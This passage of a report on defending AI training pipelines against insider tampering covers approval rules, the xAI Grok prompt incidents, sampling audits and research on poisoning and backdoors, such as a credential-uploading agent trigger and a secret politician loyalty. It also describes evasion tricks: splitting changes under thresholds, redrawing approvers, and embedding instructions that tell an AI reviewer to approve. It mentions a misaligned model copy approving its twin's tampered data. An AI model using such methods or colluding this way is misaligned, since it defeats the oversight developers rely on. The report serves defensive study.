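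A sensible rule is never to use an experiment's weights in production. Instead, the team resubmits the data and code for full review, and the platform trains again from an approved checkpoint. Retraining takes some computing time, but it avoids having to reconstruct the history of a checkpoint that nobody expected to matter.

### Which changes need full review

If every change needed full review, reviewers would soon approve most of them without reading them. The division below separates changes that can affect what the model learns to do from those that can't.

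| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training examples added, removed or edited | Full review |
| Instructions for a model that writes examples | Full review |
| Filter program, if its output changes | Full review |
| Reward code, reward model, grader instructions or reward weights | Full review |
| Starting checkpoint from outside the approved chain of runs | Full review |
| Launch check or manifest format | Full review |
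| Data mix or length of run | Full review above a set number of draws, otherwise logging |
| Filter program rewritten with identical output | Logging, plus ordinary code review |
| Number of chips, or a restart with unchanged inputs | Logging |
| Experiment that cannot feed into production | Logging |

An insider could stay below any threshold by splitting a large change into small ones. For example, they could raise a dataset's weight by four percentage points in 40 steps of a tenth of a point. To prevent this, the software should add up all the changes since the last full review and apply the threshold to the total.

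Logs are useful only if something reads them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping centralised records of all the company's critical AI development and using AI systems to analyse them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

### What the records cost

The manifest and the data take little storage. A million examples averaging 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, which one processor core can hash in under a minute. Reinforcement learning produces far more text, but even a trillion generated tokens would need only about 4 terabytes.

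Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the model's weights, gradients and other internal state at every training step, and expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes per copy. Saving a copy after each of 5,000 steps would take 10 petabytes, not counting the gradients and other internal state. Saving one every 100 steps, the interval Donaghy and colleagues chose, would take 100 terabytes and still leave investigators a checkpoint near any suspicious point in the run.

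Lost working time will probably cost more than storage, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that it discourages companies from adopting many of the measures they propose. One of their proposals, dividing the filtering work so that no team understands the whole pipeline, could also produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who do understand it. Sealed environments would be difficult to work with at first. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 of the flagged events offline from what the projects had declared, 32 failed to run, often because a file or software package was missing. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose.

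### Replaying a run

A complete manifest should in principle let a second team repeat the run and get the same checkpoint. The main obstacle is rounding, because the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which chips add the numbers, and that order varies with the number of chips and the batch size. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

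Engineers can force a fixed order, and doing so now causes less slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a 2025 demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab that got identical output from a small model 1,000 times in a row, but reduced its speed by about 61.5%. DeepSeek now reports deterministic training code with minimal overhead. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the responses and another trains on them, and the two usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) made the two agree exactly on models of about 30 billion parameters, with each step taking 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as normal. Earlier methods could reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

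Donaghy and colleagues have gone furthest towards a run that outsiders can check. Anyone can replay a single step of their model's training on an ordinary computer and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published one, so many people can share the work of checking the whole run. Training this way took about five times as long as normal training, not counting the time spent hashing the model's state at every step. Hashing reduced speed by about another 22% on the full cluster, though the team expects to remove most of this loss.

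Their model has only 1.6 billion parameters, and they made only its pretraining replayable. Reinforcement learning adds difficulties that fixed arithmetic doesn't solve. The order in which responses reach the trainer can depend on which chips finish first, and a task may call a web service that gives a different answer the next day. A second team would therefore have to accept the logged responses and check only the updates computed from them. If an insider had written false responses into the log during the run, the replay would still match the original, so the second team wouldn't detect them.

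## Choosing approvers and making approval binding

A manifest fixes what will go into a run. The company still has to decide whose approval the run needs and set up its systems to block the run without it. In 2025 xAI twice discovered that someone had changed its chatbot Grok without effective review.

### The xAI incidents

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that Musk, who runs xAI, was not involved. xAI reversed the change after people complained. Babuschkin argued that the system was working because xAI let users read Grok's prompt, but that openness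 exposed the change only after it had reached the public.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how, for several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. This time xAI had a review process, which it said "was circumvented", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company did not say who had made the change. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the added checks would stop a bad change before release.

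Both changes were to a prompt, which xAI could reverse quickly. A comparable change to fine-tuning data would have been much harder to spot and undo. The May change was also easy to notice because it affected conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball, which a competent saboteur would avoid.

### How many approvers, and from which teams

SLSA, an open standard for protecting software from tampering, precisely defines two-party review. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels of protection for source code. At the highest level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of a program. A trusted author counts as one of the two, so their change needs only one other trusted reviewer. If an outsider proposes the change, two trusted people must review it.

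Training changes that need full review seem to justify a stricter rule of two approvers besides the author, from different teams. One should understand the material well enough, for example, to tell whether the reward code measures what the author claims, or to read training examples written in Hindi. That person probably shares a manager and a deadline with the author, so the other approver should come from a team that gains nothing if the change goes in, such as security, and should report to a different executive than the author does. Anyone who helped produce the change should be ineligible, including the person who bought the data or wrote the instructions for the model that generated it.

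Adding approvers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of sound changes, two reviewers will together reject 9.75% and three will reject 14.3%. Each false rejection delays legitimate work and gives authors a reason to bypass the rule, so a third approver is worthwhile only if they catch considerably more tampering.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes something similar for whole training runs. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone who did not write the safety argument writes a dissent report looking for weaknesses in it, and the training team must respond. Then the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the argument, and any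 of them can veto the run. The guidelines also call for automated and human review of datasets. But three executives considering a whole run cannot examine every edit to its data, so the company needs a separate approval rule for edits.

In November OpenAI followed this with *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed account in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Most of the safeguards it describes contain or monitor models, and it mentions no two-person rule for training data. The closest thing to one is in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which advises multi-party approval for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Editing production training data could reasonably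 count as such an action.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that a reviewer misses a tampered change, and so approves it, with probability m. If a second reviewer judges the change independently, the chance that both miss it is

m × m = m²

With m = 0.3, the second reviewer reduces the chance of a miss from 30% to 9%. But the second reviewer may see that a respected colleague has already approved the change and not look very hard. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict with probability d, and otherwise judges independently, the chance that both miss the change is

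m × [d + (1 − d) × m]

If the second reviewer copies half the time, the figure is 19.5%. If they always copy, it is back to 30%, the same as with one reviewer. Hiding each verdict until both reviewers have submitted theirs removes the most direct cause of copying. OpenAI's dissent report may also help, because its writer's job is to disagree.

Two reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same things. Suppose that half of all tampering is crude and every reviewer misses 10% of it, while the other half is subtle and every reviewer misses 90%. The average miss rate is 50%, which would suggest that two reviewers both miss 25%. The correct figure is much higher:

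0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

A third reviewer of the same kind would lower it only to about 36.5%. The Linux kernel's reviewers were similarly uneven and caught a much smaller share of the memory errors that depended on timing.

Having reviewers work in different ways therefore helps more than adding another who works in the same way. One could read examples while the other reruns the program that generated them and compares the output. If both only read, they should at least read different examples. In case A, two reviewers who share one sample will both miss the tampering if the sample contains none of the 250 altered examples.

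Anthropic has tried an additional layer of review, a separate check that compared a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards with the constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so by October 2026 Anthropic had stopped running it routinely. A later rerun on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. There may have been nothing more to find, or both layers may have missed the same problems. Only a test with known tampering could distinguish these two explanations.

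### Collusion and random assignment

An accomplice approves a tampered change every time. Suppose 30 people besides the author are eligible to approve a change, and one of them is an accomplice. If authors choose their own approvers, the insider will always choose the accomplice. If software draws the approver at random, the accomplice comes up 1 time in 30, or about 3%. The other 29 people are honest but may still miss the tampering, so with m = 0.3 the chance that the change gets through is

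1/30 + (29/30) × 0.3 ≈ 0.32

The same reasoning gives the figures for two approvers, both of whom must approve.

| Approval rule | Chance that the tampered change passes |
|---|---|
| Author chooses one approver | 100% |
| Software draws one approver | 32% |
| Author chooses two approvers | 30% |
| Software draws two, and the second always copies the first | 32% |
| Software draws two, who judge independently | 10% |

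With one randomly drawn approver, honest mistakes account for 29 of the 32 percentage points. Recruiting more accomplices would be a poor way for the insider to improve the odds, because the insider would need 15 for an even chance that one is drawn, and anyone approached might report the attempt.

An easier trick is for an insider to submit the change, see who the approver is, and withdraw and resubmit it until an accomplice is drawn. Within 20 attempts, this would succeed about half the time. The insider could also submit something harmless and add the tampered examples only after drawing the accomplice. To prevent both, the software should fix the change's hash before it draws a name, and send a resubmitted change back to the same approver. It should also log withdrawals, since an author who often withdraws changes after learning who will review them deserves a closer look.

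Random assignment works less well for specialised material. If only four people understand the scoring code for a training environment and one of them is an accomplice, a random draw will pick the accomplice 25% of the time. A company can draw one approver from the specialists and the other from a much larger pool. The second approver may not follow all of the code but can insist on an explanation of anything that looks odd, and an attacker would have to fool or recruit that person separately.

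### When approval lapses

Approval should apply to one exact version of a change. SLSA requires review of the final revision, so if the author edits the code during review, someone has to review the edits too. For training data, software can enforce this by tying each approval to a hash of the dataset. After an edit, reviewers only need to check the differences, since it is impractical to reread a million examples because of a corrected typo.

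The safest option is to require both the original approver and a newly drawn one to review the edit, at least when it affects training examples or rewards. Returning the edit only to the original approver is efficient, but if that person is an accomplice, the author can put the tampering into the edit. Sending it only to a new approver would let an author replace a strict approver by making a trivial edit.

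SLSA also ties an approval to a particular place, such as one branch of one project, and moving the same code elsewhere generally requires another review. This matters even more for data, because a file of manipulative messages might be good for training a filter that recognises manipulation but very bad for fine-tuning an assistant that imitates its examples. The approval should specify which model and training stage the data is for.

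### Administrators, emergencies and shared logins

Whoever administers the approval system can often switch it off. An administrator could disable the approval rule, add a dataset and restore the rule five minutes later. SLSA addresses this by tracking whether a control has been in force continuously. Anything added while the control was off breaks the continuous record, and the organisation can claim the protection again only from a later revision. The launch check can use the same record to refuse any input added during a gap, provided different people administer the launch check and the approval system.

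Any change to the rule should need two people, including changes to the list of eligible approvers. Otherwise an administrator who cannot bypass the rule could add friends to the list. Deleting records is another weak point, because AI companies may have to delete people's personal data, and an insider could use this as a pretext for removing evidence. SLSA permits an organisation to remove material from a project's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that removal require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

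SLSA makes no exception for emergencies. An AI company will probably need one, but only for cases where stopping would cause serious harm and no approved version is a suitable replacement. Engineers don't need a new approval to stop a run or return to the last approved version. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's central control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

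A company can let an engineer make an urgent software fix at night and have a colleague review it in the morning, because the fix is easy to remove. The effects of training data are harder to reverse, so if one person makes an emergency change to a run, the platform should save a checkpoint first and quarantine every later checkpoint until two approvers have reviewed the change. If they reject it, the company loses the training done since the saved checkpoint, which would discourage casual use of the emergency exception. Keeping approvers on call in several time zones would also help, since a change made at 3 a.m. might otherwise go through as an emergency merely because everyone else is asleep.

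Shared logins also defeat the rule, but less visibly. If a dozen engineers use one account called "data-pipeline", the software cannot identify which of them wrote or approved a change. An older version of SLSA defined strong authentication as a method that identifies a specific person and resists theft, for example with a hardware security key. The current version mentions bans on login methods vulnerable to phishing and on access tokens that work for whoever holds them, but only as future possibilities. A company could therefore meet SLSA's highest level and still accept an approval from someone with a stolen token. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key for each approval would prevent this and stop an AI agent working on the approver's computer from approving changes itself.

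### Whether an AI agent can be the second party

An agent should not let the person who directed its work act as its independent approver. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to write a dataset change, the agent submits it from its own account, and the engineer approves it. The log lists an author and a separate approver, but only one person was involved. The person who directs an agent should therefore count as an author of its work, alongside the agent. If nobody directed the agent, two people should approve the change.

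SLSA takes much the same position by defining a trusted person as a human. Its separate "trusted robot" category covers software that an organisation authorises to do specific jobs and that no one person can influence alone. Such a robot can receive a standing exemption from two-party review, for instance to copy code between projects. The exemption covers the robot's own changes and does not let it approve anyone else's. A program that removes duplicate examples could qualify as a trusted robot, but an agent that writes examples usually would not, because whoever edits its instructions can change what it writes.

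There is a good case for letting an AI be the second party. Agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, and a rule requiring a person to read every change would either stop the work or become a formality. An AI reviewer can read every example in a dataset of a million, which no human approver has time to do. It has no career to protect and won't feel awkward about rejecting a friend's work. If it also makes different mistakes from a human reviewer, adding it could catch more tampering than adding a second human with the same blind spots as the first.

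The best argument against using a model as an approver is that two copies of the same model are not independent parties. If a misaligned agent writes tampered examples and another copy reviews them, the reviewer may share the agent's goals and approve them. Even without bad goals, the copies will tend to miss the same problems. A company could use another developer's model, which would expose confidential data, or a checkpoint from before any suspected tampering, which would be less capable. An attacker can also hide instructions in the dataset that tell the reviewing model to approve it. One engineer with permission to edit the reviewer's own instructions would control every approval it gives, without recruiting anyone.

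Nor does the threat of punishment deter a model as it does a human approver.

On balance, an AI reviewer should be able to block a change, but it should not count as one of the two approvers when a change needs full review. Overruling its objection should take two people other than the author. OpenAI already uses AI review in a more limited way. It generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to use a tool called Auto-Review, which sends actions that look dangerous back to the user. This helps against a reckless agent, but much less against an employee who wants the dangerous action to happen.

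Under this arrangement, a tired approver may read only the AI's summary and click "approve." The AI has then effectively made the decision, but the log records it as a human one. It would be more honest to let an AI reviewer decide low-impact changes alone, with its instructions under two-person control, and to reserve human approval for a set of changes small enough for people to review properly.

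### Changes ordered by executives

Multi-party approval constrains individuals and small groups, but it is weak when executives order the change and control the approvers. In the example above, random assignment worked because 29 of the 30 approvers were honest and free to refuse. If the chief executive can dismiss any of the 30, or replace them until only loyal people remain, choosing among them at random makes little difference. An executive may not need to threaten anyone, because staff usually assume that an instruction from the top has a legitimate reason.

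The xAI incidents show how little an internal rule can resolve in that situation. Platformer notes that people had long wondered whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok's answers for political reasons, and that Musk often shared claims like those Grok repeated in May. There is no public proof that he ordered either change. But xAI itself investigated the May incident, and everyone who would review Grok's prompt under its new rules worked for a company that Musk ran.

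OpenAI's formal structure gives executives a similar final say. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that advice is not enough, and that four groups should all have to agree before the company takes a risky step. It compares the existing arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not veto. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly address this by including vetoes, but only executives hold them, so they can't stop a change that all of those executives want.

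Approvers are harder to control if someone outside the chain of command protects them. A company could require its board's consent before anyone dismisses an approver or alters the approver list, and could let approvers take a disputed change directly to the board. It could also give outsiders access. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors like these could compare the approval log with what the company trained on, and their employers would decide whether they kept their jobs, although the company still decides what to show them and whether to invite them back.

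Even a rule that executives can override makes secret changes harder, because they have to persuade or replace more people, any of whom might refuse, keep a copy of the order or talk to a journalist. That protection weakens as AI agents take over more of the work.

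## Auditing a very large dataset by random sample

Approvers cannot read a million training examples, but they can read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest, as accountants do with invoices. This works well when faults are common, but if only 250 examples in a million are bad, an approver could read full-time for a week and probably still miss all of them.

### The chance of finding a tampered example

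Let p be the tampered share of the dataset. A randomly drawn example is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one tampered example is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In case A, the insider altered 250 of the 1,000,000 examples, so p is 0.00025 and a sample of 100 contains a tampered example with probability 2.5%. In case B, with 30,000 altered examples, p is 0.03 and the probability is 95%. (The formula treats each draw as if the reviewer put the example back afterwards, which makes almost no difference in a dataset this large.)

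The reviewer also has to recognise a tampered example on reading it. If the reviewer's recall is s, each draw produces a find with probability ps, and the chance of at least one find is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives the sample size for 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps) ≈ 3 / (ps)

The table shows the results for both cases, with reading time at one minute per example.

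| Reviewer's recall | Case A (0.025% tampered) | Case B (3% tampered) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,000 examples, 200 hours | 99 examples, under 2 hours |
| 50% | 24,000 examples, 400 hours | 199 examples, over 3 hours |
| 10% | 120,000 examples, 2,000 hours | 1,000 examples, 17 hours |

So a reviewer who misses half of the tampered examples they read still needs only a morning for case B, while a perfect reviewer needs five working weeks for case A and would come across about three tampered examples in that time. Records of AI agents can run to many pages, so a minute per example is optimistic for them. At ten minutes each, the perfect reviewer would need about a year.

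Nobody knows what recall to expect from a reviewer facing a competent insider, but the experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* give a rough idea for an AI reader. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random transcripts from each of three datasets, of which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% had been tampered with. Samples of that size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 tampered transcripts on average, and the model gave its highest concern rating to 5, 3 and 1 of them. That suggests a recall of between a third and a half if only the highest rating counts as a detection, though the numbers are tiny. The tampered transcripts encouraged people to commit acts such as political violence, which is much easier to recognise than a mild slant. For tampering that no reader would recognise, s is zero and no sample is big enough.

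By the same formula, two reviewers need fewer readings if they read different examples. Suppose each independently recognises half of the tampered examples. If both read the same sample, they will together recognise 75% of the tampered examples in it, and case A will take about 16,000 examples, or 32,000 readings. If they read different samples, 24,000 readings in total are enough. A small overlap is still useful because disagreements show how much each reviewer misses.

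### What a clean sample rules out

Most audits will find nothing, and the company then needs to know what it has learned. Suppose a reviewer with perfect recall finds no tampering in n examples. The largest tampered share that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a reviewer who recognises only a share s of tampered examples, the bound rises to 3/(ns).

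A clean sample of 100 therefore gives an upper bound of 3%, or 30,000 examples in this dataset. An approver who writes "I checked 100 random examples and they looked fine" has almost ruled out case B, but not any smaller amount of tampering. Reading 3,000 examples takes 50 hours and, if all of them are clean, lowers the bound to 0.1%, or 1,000 examples. If the reviewer recognises only half of the tampered examples, the bound is 2,000.

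The 95% confidence level means that a dataset with more tampering than the bound would pass such an audit less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a dataset that passes has a 95% chance of being sound. That chance also depends on how often insiders tamper with data, which auditors cannot learn from a clean sample.

### How many examples an attacker needs

An upper bound of 1,000 tampered examples is reassuring only if an insider could do little harm with nearly that many. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, then tested whether the phrase made the trained model produce gibberish. With 250 documents, the number in case A, it did so at every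 model size, but with 100 it did not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but the extra clean text did not protect them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a question contained a trigger. Success rates passed 80% with 50 to 90 tampered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve they fitted to the results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases. They caution that other curves would fit about as well.

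To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of K tampered examples, a reviewer must read about 3/K of the dataset, whatever its size. With 90 tampered examples, that is roughly 3.3%, or about 33 examples out of 1,000 and 3,300 out of 100,000. If 90 tampered examples are still enough for the insider in a dataset of a million, the reviewer would need to read 33,000, while the insider would have no more work to do. Banerjee and Aarne also conclude, in general terms, that sampling and manual inspection get harder as training datasets grow.

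In experiments from 2026, attacks on fine-tuning needed more tampered examples, but still few enough to be a concern. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained a small AI agent to upload its user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned to do this reliably from fewer than 750 tampered examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a model learned to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence after between 640 and 896 examples. For an attack with 750 examples in a dataset of a million, an auditor would need to sample about 4,000 examples, which would take 67 hours to read.

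None of these counts is a safe minimum. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the number of tampered examples fixed and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. An insider who can run experiments to choose examples could therefore probably succeed with fewer than a researcher who picks them at random.

More complex behaviour has needed far more data. Training the loyalty to a politician in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* took about 60,000 conversations, some of which taught the model when not to act on its loyalty. The model still acted on the loyalty in only about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. With 2,500 tampered documents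 in the pretraining data, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts. Their main experiments used 200 times as many documents, about 0.1% of the text, and succeeded on between 10% and 93% of prompts in the largest model, depending on the trigger.

The experiment shows that 60,000 examples were enough for one team using one method to train a secret loyalty into a model, but a better-designed dataset might need far fewer. If 60,000 were necessary, a sample of 50 from a million would usually include at least one.

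Changes that don't depend on a trigger also seem to grow with the amount of tampering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting public comments that favoured one of two rivals. A very small model preferred that rival 3 percentage points more often when the comments were 0.001% of its training text, and 18.6 points more often when they were 0.1%. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced these shifts to 1.8 and 7.4 points. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that when 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes used for fine-tuning were poisonous fish dishes, a larger share made the model behave badly more often in conversations that touched on fish or the sea.

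These results do not separate the effect of the share of tampered examples from the effect of their number, since the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size. Still, they suggest an insider who wants a strong, general slant must accept a higher risk of exposure. A reviewer who can recognise tampered examples needs to sample about 3,000 examples to find one if 0.1% of the dataset is tampered with, but only 29 if 10% is. Sampling is therefore much better suited to catching a broad slant than a small backdoor, as long as the slant is visible in individual examples.

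Even a small share of tampered examples can have a strong effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of tampered ones. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with a bird name that went out of use long ago. At most 10% of the models' later replies to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the share rose to more than 70%, while replies to other people rarely changed. The clean examples probably taught the models that the difference in answers depended on the name Michael.

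The clean examples strengthen the backdoor and also make the tampering harder for a reviewer to find, because they reduce the tampered share from 100% to about 3%. The insider still needs enough tampered examples. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 tampered examples instead of 600 in one of the models, with the same total amount of data, only 7.7% of replies showed the effect.

### Reading where tampering is more likely

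Some of Anthropic's reward code wrongly received the model's private reasoning, and Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's checks on that code. The error was present in 8% of cases, and Redwood argued that 100 random samples of exactly what the code received would probably have exposed it. The formula gives a probability above 99.9%, provided that the reader knows to look for this error. Redwood thought an earlier error, present in under 0.01% of cases, would have been harder to spot. A sample of 100 would include that error less than 1% of the time.

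The rarer error was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks it could plausibly still have affected the model's behaviour. Redwood suggests aiming some audits at especially influential parts of training like this one. Dataset reviewers can likewise read more of the data that is most likely to have been tampered with, or where tampering would do the most harm.

The basic technique is stratified sampling, in which reviewers divide the dataset into groups and draw a set number of examples from each. Suppose the million examples in case A come from 20 sources. The largest source supplied 500,000 examples and one contractor supplied 10,000. A reviewer has 40 hours, enough to read 2,400 examples, and recognises every tampered example they read. The reviewer could draw all 2,400 from the whole dataset, draw 120 from each source, or split the time equally between the two methods.

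| Where the 250 tampered examples are | Whole dataset | 120 per source | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered across all sources | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| All in the contractor's 10,000 | 45% | 95% | 84% |
| All in the largest source | 45% | 6% | 28% |

Equal quotas are very good at catching a small supplier who tampers with their own data, because 250 bad examples are 2.5% of the contractor's file. But they leave less review time for the largest source, and an insider who can write to that source and knows the rule will put the tampered examples there. Splitting the time is a reasonable compromise, and extra hours should go to the large sources first.

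Reviewers can use the provenance records in the run manifest to group examples by source, author and generating model, and each grouping can expose different problems. Grouping by author brings together one person's examples, which may be spread across ten sources. Grouping by generating model can reveal the effect of a single bad instruction on examples that many people requested. Software can draw one sample that meets a quota for every group.

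Reviewers should sample most heavily from examples that one person controlled throughout, such as those the same engineer generated, filtered and uploaded. If 20,000 of the million examples reached the dataset this way and include all 250 tampered ones, 1.25% of that group is tampered. A reviewer who recognises tampered examples would then need to read only about 240 from the group for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which takes four hours instead of the 200 needed when sampling the whole dataset.

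An even simpler way to reduce the reading is to sample only what has changed since the last approved version. If an insider hides 250 tampered examples in an update of 10,000, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading about 120 randomly chosen examples from the update. This works only if the earlier version was sound, so the older data still needs occasional audits.

Reviewers should give extra weight to data that arrives late in training only if the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, is still high at that point. When Souly and colleagues put all the tampered examples at the end of fine-tuning, the attack worked well with 100 or more of them. When they put the examples at the beginning, it mostly failed because the clean data that followed removed the backdoor. Tampering at the very end also had little effect when they gradually reduced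 the learning rate, as many training runs do. Reviewers should still check the rest of the data, since tampered examples spread evenly through the run were the most effective of all.

Reviewers should sample from the final training files, after every filter has run, and in proportion to how often the run will use each example. Otherwise a dataset that the run uses five times gets the same scrutiny as one that it uses once.

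Reading some groups of examples more heavily than others complicates the rule of three. A reviewer who finds no tampering in 240 examples from one engineer can put an upper bound of 1.25% on the tampered share of that engineer's data, but has learned nothing about anyone else's. The audit record should therefore give a separate bound for each group, with the number of examples read and the recall the reviewer assumed.

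### Keeping the author from predicting the sample

The formulas assume that the author cannot influence which examples the reviewers read. If the author can predict the sample, even a sample of 24,000 leaves 976,000 other positions for tampered examples. Reading the first few hundred rows of a file has the same weakness, because the author decides what goes there.

Anyone who knows the random seed can predict the sample, so the platform should generate the seed only after recording the dataset's hash, as it does when choosing approvers. After the review, it adds the seed to the audit record so that others can redraw the sample and confirm that the reviewers read the right examples.

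The author should not prepare the sample for reading either. An author who exports 100 examples into a spreadsheet could leave out the system prompts, which might contain a trigger, or substitute clean versions. Reviewers should open the examples directly from the files that the platform hashed, so that they see everything the model will be trained on.

The platform should also fix the sample size beforehand and log every draw. In case B, about 1 in 20 random samples of 100 examples contains no tampered examples, so an accomplice who could keep redrawing would soon have a clean sample to show. If the author withdraws the dataset and resubmits it, the platform should draw a new seed, because the author may have learned from the reviewers' questions which examples they had read.

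## Screening every example automatically

A person can read about 2,400 training examples in a 40-hour week. Software can check a million, often within a day or two, and give each one a score or a flag. It will miss some tampered examples and flag some sound ones. When tampering is rare, nearly all the flags are false, even if the software is good.

### Screens that read the text

The simplest screen searches every example for listed words, such as politicians' names, and outputs the matches. A frequency check, which needs no list, counts each phrase in the new dataset, divides by its count in an older dataset that the company trusts, and outputs the phrases with the highest ratios. If an odd trigger phrase appears in 250 of a million examples but only twice in a trusted dataset of the same size, its ratio of 125 will put it near the top, along with the names of new products and recent news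 events. Neither check helps much when the insider uses ordinary words, such as the date that served as the trigger in *SilentCall*.

Duplicate detection finds groups of nearly identical examples. This can expose an insider who generated thousands of examples from a few templates, though honest engineers use templates too. Outlier detection uses a neural network to convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then flags the examples whose embeddings are furthest from the rest, such as garbled text or coded messages. It misses tampered examples that read like normal answers, because their embeddings are close to those of normal answers. In a varied dataset, most of the examples it flags are harmless, such as Welsh poetry or chess notation.

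A language-model judge rates an example according to written instructions, as Claude Haiku did for the transcripts in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Companies can use similar judges to monitor reinforcement learning. Unlike a word count, a judge can recognise an answer that makes excuses for a politician. But a judge that sees one example at a time cannot tell whether the dataset makes the same excuses for the politician's rivals. Giving it batches of examples on the same subject should help.

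In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough judge, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. They used eight harmful fine-tuning datasets, whose examples pass content moderation individually, and five harmless ones. The agent investigated each fine-tuning job 20 times and gave it a risk score. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 23.1% of the harmful jobs when it could only open training examples one by one, and 56.2% with all its tools, which let it summarise the whole dataset, run code and question the model before and after training. The false positive rate is rough, since 1% of the 100 audits of harmless jobs is a single audit. When the agent had only the data, one of the hardest cases was a dataset in which 1% of the examples were harmful. The tampered share in case A is 40 times smaller.

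A classifier is a model, often a small one, trained on examples labelled as tampered or sound. It estimates the probability that each new example has been tampered with, and the company flags every example above a threshold. Classifiers can need much less compute than a large judge, but they may miss kinds of tampering that weren't in their training set. A company that has never caught an insider tampering with its data has to create the tampered examples for training.

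An attack can also get past all of these screens. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 dataset-level defences, including word-frequency checks, outlier detection, a judge and a classifier, and none reliably stopped an attack designed to leave nothing suspicious in the text.

### Predicting what the data will teach

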